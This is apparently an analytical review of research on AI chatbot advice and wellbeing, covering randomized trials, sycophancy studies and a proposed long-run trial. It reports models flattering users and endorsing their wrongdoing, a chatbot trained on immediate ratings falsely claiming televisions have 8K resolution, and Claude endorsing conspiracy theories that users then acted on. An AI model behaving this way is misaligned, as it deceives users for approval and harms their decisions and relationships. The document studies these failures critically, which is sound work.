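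People found all three chatbots more useful as the week went on. Usefulness ratings rose by 0.14 points per session, and ratings of closeness to the chatbot rose by 0.15. Neither kind of personalisation detectably changed these trends. The analysis left out anyone who missed a session, so the increases might not apply to people who lose interest early.

By the end of the week, people who had used the chatbot with no personal information, or the one with a memory, felt less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice than they had before. People whose chatbot had a questionnaire profile did not become less comfortable asking friends and experts. Averaged across the trial, people ended the week more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking an acquaintance, friend or expert.

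Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with a ready-made profile seems less human than one that remembers earlier conversations, so people are less inclined to treat it as a replacement for a friend. This explanation for the difference between the groups is plausible, but the trial did not test it.

The trial also can't show that the chatbots caused the fall in comfort, because every participant used one. Five days of thinking about strained relationships might by itself make people warier of their friends. A fourth group that wrote about the same topics without a chatbot could have shown whether the chatbots were responsible.

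Regret did not differ detectably between the three groups. The measure covered regret about the information people had shared and their decisions during the study, so it does not show whether people regret a major life decision, such as leaving a marriage, years later. The comparison also does not show how much regret people would have felt without AI advice.

The researchers took their last measurement on the fifth day and did not measure any later life outcomes. A man who decided on Wednesday to stop lending money to his brother would have lived with that decision for only two days when the study ended on Friday. He could say how useful the chatbot seemed, but he could hardly say whether he and his brother were better off.

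The personalisation results partly contrast with those of the AI Security Institute. After the first session, people using either of the chatbots set up to personalise were 0.35 to 0.41 SD less receptive to advice than people using the basic one. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot which seems to know too much too soon puts people off. But people were also less receptive to the chatbot with a memory, which had no stored information on the first day, so the instructions about how to personalise may have caused the difference, rather than any personal information. The gap narrowed over the week, especially for the chatbot with a profile.

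An earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues (2025), summarised by Akbulut and colleagues, also varied whether a chatbot could see past conversations. Access to them did not detectably change people's social or emotional health, but it made people more likely to see the chatbot as a friend than as a tool. The three trials suggest that giving a chatbot personal information can change how people respond to it, but they provide little evidence that it improves people's lives.

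### Two weeks without AI

Other researchers have studied chatbot use in general, which includes more than advice. Some, such as Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI in their four-week trial, ask people to use a chatbot. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, argue that introducing people to AI shows its effects only on new users. They therefore paid existing ChatGPT users to stop using it.

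The researchers randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Both groups joined a study and gave something up, which should make their expectations more alike. A browser extension blocked 36 websites, and the researchers checked for messages sent to ChatGPT from other devices.

Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. People in the 14-day group also reported more in-person contact and more social support. The groups showed no detectable difference in how long they worked. Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state or on broader measures of wellbeing at either point.

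The evidence on loneliness is only suggestive. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the first one about 3% of the time. Also, 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey of the main trial, compared with 74% of the one-day group. One likely reason is that people earned an $80 bonus for two weeks without AI and $5.71 for one day. If the people who left the one-day group mostly had busy social lives, the remaining members would be lonelier on average, and giving up AI would look more beneficial than it was. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they reweighted the data to allow for the uneven losses, but reweighting can only correct for differences they recorded.

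People who have given up AI for two weeks also know what the study is about, so some may have made a point of seeing friends, or remembered doing so more readily when surveyed.

This was not a trial of personal advice. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected. But it does show an effect that the advice trials could miss, because about 8% of the 14-day group's written comments on their social lives described turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. Without a chatbot, Ruth might have spent that evening on the phone to her sister. In that case, the value of the chatbot's advice depends partly on what the call would have done for her, including in ways unrelated to her job.

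### The trials side by side

| | One advice session | Five days of relationship advice | Two weeks without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does personal advice help more than a casual chat? | Does personalised advice affect people differently? | What happens when regular users stop? |
| Participants | 2,302 | 992 | 625 |
| Comparison group | Talked to a chatbot about hobbies | Used a chatbot without personal information | Gave up AI for one day |
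| Length | 20 minutes | 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days | 14 days |
| Last measurement | Two to three weeks after the session | Day five | Two weeks after the 14 days |
| Main outcomes | Following advice, wellbeing | Closeness, receptiveness to advice, comfort with advisers, regret | Loneliness, emotional state, wellbeing |
| Result | More people followed advice, no lasting difference in wellbeing | Usefulness rose in all groups, comfort with human advisers fell in two, no difference in regret | Less loneliness, no detectable change in wider wellbeing |

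Only the first of these trials compared personal advice with something else and then measured wellbeing after people had time to act. The second can't show whether advice is better than no advice, since everyone received it. The third tested the loss of a tool that people used mostly for purposes other than personal advice. Because the trials tested three different questions, combining their "no difference" results in the table would not strengthen the case against AI advice.

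### Why was there no lasting benefit?

ITmedia reports that by the follow-up, wellbeing in both groups had returned to where it started. The hobby conversation therefore does not seem to have produced a lasting improvement. If it had, an equal benefit from advice would have gone undetected, because the trial would have found no difference between the groups.

Both conversations could still have protected people from a fall in wellbeing. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a paper on a six-week randomized trial of a wellbeing app for American students, uses "buffering" for this kind of protection and "boosting" for a rise in wellbeing above its starting level. The app, Flourish, includes a chatbot called Sunnie that talks with students and suggests ways of coping.

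Suppose students begin a term with an average life evaluation of 6.5. By the exams, students with an app are still at 6.5 and students without it have fallen to 6.1. The app has made a difference of 0.4 points, but researchers who look only at its users would see no effect. The AI Security Institute's trial had no group that went without a conversation, so it could not detect a decline that both kinds of conversation prevented. This seems a bigger concern for a study of students during a stressful term than for a trial of the British public over three ordinary weeks.

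Twenty minutes may also be too little, since a counsellor would rarely expect to change someone's life in one short meeting. A chatbot that checked in every week could adjust its advice as things went wrong. But more advice does not guarantee more benefit. Couples who attended the Building Strong Families classes averaged 21 hours, and the programme had not improved relationships three years later. Repeated use of a chatbot could also cause harms that a single session doesn't, if it makes people less willing to ask their friends for advice or leaves them lonelier.

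Some advice needs a longer follow-up than other advice. Three weeks is long enough for someone to start going to bed earlier and feel the difference, but too short for most career changes. In Levitt's coin-toss study, the gain from important changes was clear only at six months.

Waiting longer might still not reveal a benefit in the average. Suppose the conversation leads one person in 20 to make a major change, which eventually raises that person's wellbeing score by 0.5. The average gain for everyone offered the conversation is

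0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025

This is within the range that the trial could not rule out, even though the advice would have transformed some lives.

The remaining explanation is that the advice did not help. Many people who ask how to sleep better have already heard about caffeine and screens, so a chatbot that repeats the usual suggestions adds little. In the trial, people were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them. This fits the idea that familiar advice has less effect, although the researchers did not randomize how surprising the advice was.

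For everyday problems, this explanation is the most convincing. The estimate at two to three weeks is precise, and the later version of the trial reached the same conclusion with more people and three models. The evidence is much weaker for major decisions, because few participants seem to have asked about one and the trial ended too early to show how those decisions turned out. Someone who asked whether to leave a job and resigned the next morning might still have been working there when the final questionnaire arrived.

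## Rated helpfulness and eventual benefit in AI training

The trials of AI advice ended too early to show how most major decisions turned out, and developers usually collect the ratings they use in preference training even earlier. People typically press thumbs-up, or choose the better of two answers, while the conversation is still on their screen. If these ratings poorly predict how people's lives go, training could make a chatbot's advice more popular without making it better.

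### The argument and its weak points

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give a version of this argument, which has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People rate advice before they know how it will turn out.
2. Their ratings therefore depend on how much they expect it to help.
3. Preference training makes a chatbot give more of the answers that people rate highly.
4. Raising people's expectations can be easier than improving their outcomes.
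5. Preference training can therefore produce advice that people expect to help them more but that helps them less.

Some ratings come after the outcome. Someone who asks how to word an apology may send it and report back in the same chat an hour later. Such a report is much less likely for a resignation, and a rating from Ruth in the third month would also have been misleading.

Ratings may also measure something other than expected benefit. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people briefly discuss a personal situation with three chatbots. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. Asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the one that agreed. These people were more likely than those who chose another chatbot to say that their choice understood them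 best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. This finding weakens the second premise, but it doesn't make ratings safer to train on, because feeling understood may have even less to do with later benefit than a forecast of benefit does.

Developers also train on signals other than users' ratings. Anthropic, for example, has a copy of Claude grade answers against a written standard. But a better standard may not remove the problem. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tested a scoring model that developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes gave higher scores to answers with more potential to distort people's beliefs or take over their decisions.

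The most important objection is that early ratings may still be a reasonable guide to benefit, because people can often tell a careful answer from a careless one. In *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026), raters with experience of giving advice, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, compared replies to posts about self-discipline without being told who wrote the replies. They preferred replies from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 to the most popular replies on Reddit, and their preference was stronger when they considered long-term benefit. But these judgments were forecasts, and nobody checked whether the people who wrote the posts would have done better with the AI's advice.

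### Why a correlation may not be enough

Training can make ratings and benefits diverge even if they are correlated at first. Suppose a chatbot gives people in Ruth's position four kinds of answer, and training changes how often it gives each one.

| Answer | Rating (1 to 5) | Effect on life evaluation after a year | Share before training | After light training | After heavy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
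| Ignores their savings | 2 | 0 | 30% | 7% | 0% |
| Lists general pros and cons | 3 | +0.2 | 35% | 21% | 0% |
| Works out how long their savings would last | 4 | +0.5 | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| Calls the plan brave and promises clients | 5 | −0.1 | 5% | 22% | 90% |
| **Average rating** | | | **3.1** | **3.9** | **4.9** |
| **Average effect** | | | **+0.22** | **+0.27** | **−0.04** |

In this example, training multiplies each answer's share by e^(*k* × rating) and then rescales the shares to total 100%. The value of *k* is 1 for light training and 4 for heavy training.

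Before training, the correlation between ratings and effects is 0.64, which would reassure most researchers. Light training improves the advice by replacing many careless answers with careful ones. Heavy training makes the advice worse than it was at the start because it favors the flattering answer, which has the highest rating but was initially too rare to lower the correlation much. Ratings rise steadily throughout, so a developer who looked only at them would miss the decline.

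The example shows that the argument can be right even if ratings are informative. Whether it is right about real chatbots depends on how often they flatter people, whether people reward them for it, and what happens to those people afterwards.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on three sets of messages. The first contained 3,027 general requests for advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The third contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as lying about when a document was sent.

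The models endorsed the user's behaviour in 51% of the disputes and 47% of the statements about harmful acts. Cheng and colleagues report that the models' rate for general requests was 48% higher than the human rate of 39%, and that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did overall. These differences appear to be in percentage points, since the human rate for the disputes was 0% and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the general requests.

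These rates are good evidence that models side with users too readily, but they do not show how often this happens in everyday use. For general requests, they include only answers that clearly took a side, which were 885 of the 3,027 for the median model. The 0% for the disputes follows from how the researchers chose the posts, and any one reader might have disagreed with the verdict. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), adds that the models had to answer these posts with only a verdict, whereas in an ordinary chat they could have said that both sides had a point.

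In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew it after a public backlash over the model's flattery. Cheng and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, so the tendency they found was not confined to the April update.

Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 38% in conversations about spirituality and 25% in those about relationships. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones (0.12 × 0.25 / 0.09). We cannot compare the 9% directly with the results for the 11 models, because it is a share of all guidance conversations, including those in which Claude took no side.

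Claude's sycophancy rate was 18% when people pushed back against its answers and 9% when they did not. People pushed back most often about relationships. Anthropic used these patterns to write practice scenarios for training its next models. It then tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, presenting the earlier replies as the new model's own. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6.

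The new training may not be the only cause of the improvement, because Anthropic changed other things between the two models. Another limitation is that an automatic grader made the judgments, though staff checked a small sample of them. Still, the result suggests that developers can reduce sycophancy when they measure it.

### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to find out how sycophancy affects people. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a past conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

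People who talked to the approving version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher and were 13% more willing to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who got approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who got disapproval.

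This fits the prediction that people may prefer advice that serves them worse, but the experiments did not track what happened to anyone's relationships. Some of the 800 may have been right not to apologise. The comparison chatbot criticised people's behaviour, so the gap combines the effects of approval and criticism. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

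Ibrahim and colleagues did compare a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, in a single-conversation study of 1,099 people. The sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral one did. These outcomes differ from willingness to apologise, but the result suggests that criticism from the earlier comparison chatbot explains part of the gap.

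Their longest study followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about subjects such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations where the person might be making a mistake, so that agreement could do harm.

| Compared with the neutral chatbot | Result for the sycophantic chatbot |
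|---|---|
| Helpfulness of the conversations | Higher |
| Intention to act on the advice | Stronger |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions (1 to 7) | 5.51, against 5.70 |
| Time spent with other people | No detectable difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No detectable difference |
| Emotional wellbeing | No detectable difference |

The drop in social satisfaction was 0.20 SD, enough to move someone from the middle of the neutral group to about the 42nd percentile. The result was exploratory, although the researchers had planned the measure in advance. People spent as much time with others as before, so they may have begun to expect more attentiveness from their friends after using a chatbot that, unlike friends, did not get tired or change the subject.

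The more highly rated chatbot was no better for people on any of these later measures and slightly worse on one. This is the best evidence so far that immediate ratings of AI advice can diverge from later wellbeing. But the divergence was small, and three weeks is too short to tell whether the advice itself led to worse decisions.

### When people act on what the chatbot told them

Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for any that might lead people to believe something false, let Claude make moral judgments for them, or act against their own values. The most common severe risk, that of forming false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average.

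The researchers also found a small number of users who had acted on a conversation and then returned to it. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, relatives or people they were attracted to messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it at once, and some wrote that the message "wasn't me". In another group of about the same size, people had come to believe conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Most still believed the theories, and some had ended relationships or sent hostile messages because of them.

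A later rating would probably have exposed the problem in the first group, but not in the second. People judge an outcome using beliefs that the advice may have changed, so asking them later does not always reveal the problem. The men in the Cambridge-Somerville study still praised their counsellors after 30 years.

These cases cannot show how common either reaction is, because the researchers could identify only people who returned to the same chat and described what had happened. Someone who sent a drafted message and was happy with the reply had little reason to mention it. Sharma and colleagues also accept that some people may have given high ratings because they sincerely want to hand over their decisions.

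### Asking for the rating after the outcome

Liang and colleagues propose a way to collect ratings after the outcome without waiting for it. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, works as follows:

1. A user, real or simulated, asks a chatbot for advice.
2. The user makes a decision based on the answer.
3. A second model simulates what happens next.
4. An evaluator sees the simulated outcome and rates the advice. In the experiments, the evaluator compared two conversations and chose the better one.
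5. The developers train the chatbot to give the kind of advice that gets the higher rating.

In one example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on sale is listed as having it. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings says that two of them do, while one trained with hindsight says that none does. The ratings in the table are invented, while the last row uses the researchers' own scoring.

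| | Falsely promises 8K | Says that none has 8K |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's decision | Buys a television | Buys nothing |
| Rating straight after the chat | 5 | 3 |
| Simulated outcome | The picture is not 8K | The customer still has the money |
| Rating after the outcome | 1 | 3 |
| True benefit | −1 | 0 |

Training on the immediate ratings would reward the lie, and training on the later ones would reward honesty. (If a customer buys something suitable, the benefit is the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid. Someone who pays $1,800 when a suitable set costs $1,440 scores 0.8.)

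The method works because it separates two effects of the chatbot's answer. Let *a* be what the customer does, *s* the facts, such as the television's resolution, and *U*(*s*, *a*) how well things turn out. The two ratings are then roughly

before the outcome: average of *U*(*s*, *a*) over what the customer believes about *s*

after the simulation: average of *U*(*s*, *a*) over what the simulator assumes about *s*

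The chatbot can influence *a* in both cases. But if the developers keep the conversation out of the simulator's instructions, the chatbot can change the customer's beliefs about the television without changing the simulator's. Overpraising the television then raises the rating only if it leads to a purchase that turns out well in the simulation.

Liang and colleagues first tested the method using Meta's Llama-3.1-70B as the customer, evaluator and simulator. A smaller model trained on immediate ratings received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average true benefit was −0.71. When the model was trained on hindsight ratings instead, its average rating was 0.41 and its average true benefit was 0.18. The researchers found the same pattern with restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing online courses.

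They then recruited 200 people to shop with a chatbot trained in one of the two ways. Each person had a list of products and a requirement to meet.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choices to return the item | 64% | 23% |

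The two chatbots look equally good if we consider only the first row. The results are strong evidence that training on immediate ratings can go wrong and that hindsight can help, at least when a chatbot knows facts that the customer cannot check. But the participants were shopping to meet requirements that the researchers had given them, so they did not have to live with a bad purchase.

### If the simulator is wrong about a marriage

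A simulator can check whether a television has 8K resolution in a list of features. It has no such list for a marriage, so it would have to predict how two people's lives would go if they stayed together and if they separated. Predictions of life outcomes are poor even when they use thousands of facts about each family, and the difference between two choices is even harder to check.

Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator can contain mistakes and still be useful, because the chatbot has no incentive to mislead the user about them. When they used the model they were training as a weaker simulator, the average true benefit fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than the −0.71 with immediate ratings. However, this test was also about shopping, where the facts were available.

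If the simulator is sometimes too optimistic and sometimes too pessimistic about similar couples, its errors will mostly cancel out over thousands of training examples, but not if it is wrong in the same direction every time. Suppose 100 people ask whether to leave their partner, and leaving would raise the life evaluations of 30 of them by 1 point and lower those of the other 70 by 1 point.

| Simulator | Predicted effect for the 30 | Predicted effect for the 70 | Advice that training rewards | Average true effect if everyone follows it |
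|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +1.0 | −1.0 | The 30 leave, the 70 stay | +0.3 |
| 1.5 points too hopeful about leaving | +2.5 | +0.5 | Everyone leaves | −0.4 |
| 1.5 points too gloomy about leaving | −0.5 | −2.5 | Everyone stays | 0 |

With the hopeful simulator, the evaluator would read about 100 people thriving on their own and rate the advice highly. The chatbot would learn to recommend whatever the simulator overrates, just as a chatbot trained on immediate ratings learns to say whatever users overrate. It would not need to deceive anyone to do this.

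A simulator could easily learn such a bias from what people write online about their careers, if those whose businesses succeeded are more likely to write. The bias would be harder to notice if the simulator were the chatbot's own model, because the advice and the simulated outcome would share the same error.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complicated, multi-stage situations will need simulations that adapt as events unfold. Researchers would still need to check these simulations against what happened to real people. Until then, hindsight simulation seems most promising for personal advice questions with checkable answers, such as whether a pension scheme charges for early withdrawal or a course leads to a recognised qualification.

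### Less flattery and better lives

Reducing sycophancy is worthwhile for honesty alone, but it is a different goal from improving people's lives. Anthropic's retraining result is only about what Claude wrote. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people's emotional wellbeing did not differ between the sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots. The UK AI Security Institute's trial had also found no lasting gain in wellbeing from personal advice.

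Sometimes the user is right. Suppose Leila's husband controls her bank account and reads her messages, and she asks a chatbot whether she is overreacting. If its developers trained it to challenge people's accounts of their relationships, it may ask her to consider his point of view. That response would rate better on a crude measure of sycophancy than telling her that her worry is justified.

Advice can also improve without becoming much less sycophantic. Liang and colleagues tested their shopping models on a general measure of sycophancy, where lower is better. The model trained on immediate ratings scored 0.700, and the one trained with hindsight scored 0.667. The regret rate fell much more, from 64% to 23%. Most of the shoppers' gain probably came from accurate facts about the products.

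A franker chatbot might have asked Ruth what she would do if her only client paid late. She might then have waited for a second client and avoided the bad months, or waited so long that she never left.

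## Designing a long-run test of AI advice

Only a trial that followed people for years could show whether a franker chatbot would leave people like Ruth better off. The trial designed here is for employed people deciding whether to change jobs. The closest registered trial began in 2026. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya* (Baier, 2026) describes a plan to randomly assign about 4,000 young jobseekers to an AI career tool, a human mentor, both or neither, and to measure the main results six to nine months later.

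### Who takes part and what they get

Participants would have a job, expect to decide within six months whether to leave it, and put their chance of leaving between 20% and 80%. People outside that range have almost made up their minds, so advice would rarely change what they did, but following them would cost just as much. The study would exclude anyone facing abuse at work or a mental health crisis, and staff would put them in touch with a professional.

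Before the lottery, everyone would rate their life, describe their savings and say how much they value pay, free time and interesting work. They would also decide whether to let researchers see their employment records. Researchers need these answers first because the advice could change them.

| What researchers randomize | What they learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Access to an AI adviser | Whether offering it changes people's lives | People without it can open another chatbot |
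| Style of advice | Which way of advising works better | The difference may be very small |
| Model version | Whether a newer model advises better | Developers may retire both before the results arrive |

This trial would mainly randomize access, giving half of the participants three sessions with an AI adviser over a month. A second lottery within that half would determine whether the adviser recommends a choice or only asks questions and works through the finances. Baier's trial also has a second lottery, in which some people with the AI tool get only a recommendation and others also get a conversation that helps them act on it.

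The comparison on style might find no difference. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long trial that varied how much a chatbot sought a relationship with its users. The trial found no detectable effect on emotional health, with a range from −0.05 to 0.05 SD.

The other half of the participants could get no advice, a human adviser or a neutral decision aid. People who get nothing have little reason to answer a survey two years later. A comparison with human advisers would show whether AI can replace them, but they are expensive, and Baier's trial needs 80 to 100 mentors for about 2,000 jobseekers. A decision aid seems the best choice. It would be a website that takes as long to use as the AI sessions, explains notice periods and savings, and recommends nothing. If both groups did equally well, the AI adviser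 might still be better than nothing, but there would be no evidence that it was better than the decision aid.

### Outcomes and dates

Before anyone enrolled, the researchers would register one main outcome, life evaluation after two years, so they could not later pick whichever result looked best.

| Time after the lottery | What researchers collect | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| One month | Use of the adviser, other advice, steps taken | People still remember what they did |
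| Six months | Job changes, life evaluation, yesterday's mood, partner's life evaluation | Detect early changes and serious harm |
| Two years | The same, plus decision regret | Main result |
| Five and ten years | Employment records, one question on life evaluation | Detect effects that fade, grow or change sign |

Baier's trial has a useful measure for people whose standards change. It scores each person's later job by the preferences they stated beforehand. Suppose Ruth had given pay a weight of 0.6 and free time a weight of 0.4. If her old job scored 7 for pay and 4 for free time, and her new work scores 5 and 8, then

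old job: 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.8

new work: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.2

By now Ruth may care mostly about free time and think the change was enormous. By her earlier standards, it was a small improvement.

Baier also plans to check whether guidance informs people or merely persuades them. If it merely persuades them, they should act on it more at first but later regret it more and give up sooner.

### How many people the trial needs

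Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and accept a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none. According to Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists*, the number of people needed in each group is then

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

where *d* is the difference between the groups in SDs. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, rounds 15.7 up to 16 to make the formula easier to memorise.

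Suppose following the AI's advice raises life evaluations by 0.10 SD, or 0.2 points if the SD is 2. The difference between the groups will be smaller if some people would have done the same thing anyway.

| Share of people whose action depends on their group | Difference between groups | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 SD | About 1,570 |
| 50% | 0.05 SD | About 6,300 |
| 16% | 0.016 SD | About 61,000 |

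The 16% is the gap in reported advice-following between the personal-advice and hobby groups in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues. It is only a rough guide to how many people would change jobs because of a chatbot.

In the World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited*, the economist David McKenzie explains this steep rise. He adds that the rule can overstate the loss of power if the people who gain most from a programme are the ones who take it up. In his example, cutting take-up from 100% to 50% reduces power from 99.7% to 64.7% if take-up is unrelated to the gains, but only to 90.4% if the people with the most to gain always take part. With advice, the people who would gain most may be less likely to take it up, as happened among the German brokerage customers.

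The required sample size depends just as much on the assumed benefit of 0.10 SD. If following the advice were worth a full SD, as Levitt's coin-toss estimate implied for important changes, the trial would need only about 610 people in each group even in the 16% case, but it would be unwise to plan on a benefit that large.

Asking people to rate their lives beforehand makes the trial more precise. If the early and late ratings have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the early ones multiplies the required sample by 1 − 0.6², or 0.64. If a quarter of participants drop out within two years, the researchers must also divide by 0.75. In the 50% case, they would have to recruit

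2 × 6,280 × 0.64 / 0.75 ≈ 10,700 people

In the 16% case, they would need more than 100,000. A pilot could show which figure is closer by measuring how much the AI adviser changes what people do. It could also reveal faults in the adviser. Akbulut and colleagues ran a two-day pilot with 119 people, saw the chatbot escalate the emotional content of conversations, and rewrote its instructions.

Very large trials are possible if researchers can rely on administrative records. Kelley et al. (2025), in *Job Seekers' Beliefs and Labor Market Demand*, planned to invite 500,000 people to a trial of AI career recommendations and expected about 10% to take part. However, employment records do not measure how satisfied people are with their lives.

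### Dropouts, false reports and other chatbots

A difference of 0.05 SD is only 0.1 points, so uneven attrition could easily create or hide it. Suppose the two full groups are equally happy, but the missing quarter of the AI group is 0.3 points less happy than the missing quarter of the other. Among the people who reply, the AI group will then appear 0.1 points happier. To limit this, researchers could pay people for each survey and visit or telephone a random sample of those who do not reply. This would take money from recruitment, so the trial might have to start with fewer people.

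People may also say they followed advice when they did not. If the advice was to quit a job, it is better to ask when they handed in their notice than whether they followed the advice. Employment records can confirm that they left, but these records arrive late and show only job changes.

Participants given the decision aid may use ChatGPT at home. If 90% of the AI group use the AI adviser and 40% of the decision-aid group get equally good advice from another chatbot, the difference in use falls from 90 to 50 percentage points. The trial then needs more than three times as many people.

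Forbidding participants to use other chatbots could make the results less reliable. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial in which software developers had to do a random half of their tasks without AI (METR, 2026). Some developers refused to join, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR concluded that the trial did not reliably measure how much AI sped up the developers' work. It suggests shorter experiments and higher pay, but neither would persuade many people to avoid chatbots for two years.

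A better approach is to let people use whatever help they like and ask what they used. The trial would then measure the benefit of this adviser over the help people already find. This is narrower than testing whether AI advice helps at all, but it may be more useful to a developer.

Whether people chose to use AI also matters within the AI group. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports this for emotional support. If the same holds for career advice, a trial that assigns people to a chatbot could underestimate the benefit to people who seek one out.

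To detect effects on families, researchers could ask partners to rate their own lives, and keep asking them even if the couple separates. An invitation could reveal to a partner that the participant is thinking of resigning, so researchers should contact partners only with the participant's permission. Some partners will refuse, and requiring permission will leave out some of the couples under the most strain.

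### Results for a model that no longer exists

Luettgau and colleagues tested a May 2024 version of GPT-4o and followed participants for only two to three weeks, but their paper didn't appear until November 2025. If researchers spent six months recruiting, two years following people up and six months on the analysis, their main result would be about a model at least three years old.

Researchers could let participants switch to newer models during the trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study that allowed this when Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through, although only 11% of participants used it. Switching is realistic, but in a long trial the measured effect would be an average over several models. Even small updates to a model can affect results. *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) says that an unannounced update to GPT-4o may have weakened its results.

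It seems better to keep one version of the model for all the advice sessions, which last only a month for each person. An open-weight model, which researchers can run on their own computers, would make this easier, but it might be less capable than the chatbots most people use.

Some of the findings could still apply to later models.

| Finding | Would it carry over to a later model? |
|---|---|
| How changing jobs affects undecided people | Largely, if the job market is similar and the advice affected lives mainly through job changes |
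| How ratings at six months predict ratings at two years | Largely, if the new advice affects people in similar ways |
| Whether asking questions works better than recommending | Partly, if the new model can follow the same instructions |
| How many people act on the advice | Probably not, because models differ in how persuasive they are |
| How often the advice is harmful | No, but researchers can test this again quickly |

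Researchers could also put the participants' original questions to the new model. If it gives 850 of 1,000 people the same recommendation as the old one, the original trial would still be informative about those 850 but would provide little information about the other 150. Researchers could then run a short new trial to measure early results and use a surrogate index to predict the later ones.

Replacing the people in that short trial with simulated users would be even quicker, but *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) explains why this is risky. The simulated reactions would stand in for people's early reactions, which would in turn stand in for their later lives, and a mistake at either step could reverse the conclusion.

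### Cheaper ways to follow people

Developers often release changes gradually, which lets them run an experiment. Suppose a company gives a new style of advice to a random half of its users in January and to everyone else in July. By the following year, all users have the new style, so comparing the two halves shows little about its long-run effect. But people who asked for the first time between January and June about leaving a job made their decisions with different advice, depending on which half they were in. The company could follow these people for years. It would have to include everyone from their first question, because users who liked the new style might ask more often.

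Researchers could link users of AI advice to their employment records, with consent. *Adapting to AI* (Chuan et al., 2026) describes a plan to do this for students who receive information about AI's effect on occupations and can discuss it with a chatbot. Using records is cheap and reduces attrition.

A year after users ask for advice, chatbots could also ask them how their lives are going. Anthropic has already interviewed roughly 81,000 people about what they want from AI, and removed identifying details before its researchers analyzed the answers. Follow-up questions alone wouldn't show how users' lives would have gone without the advice, and people with good news may be more likely to reply.

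These methods work best together. Researchers can use a gradual release to create the random comparison, survey users to measure wellbeing, and use records to check who has stopped replying. For a developer with millions of users, this combination is probably more practical than recruiting 100,000 volunteers. Comparing the chatbot with a decision aid or a human adviser still requires a separate trial.

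### Randomizing advice on a serious choice

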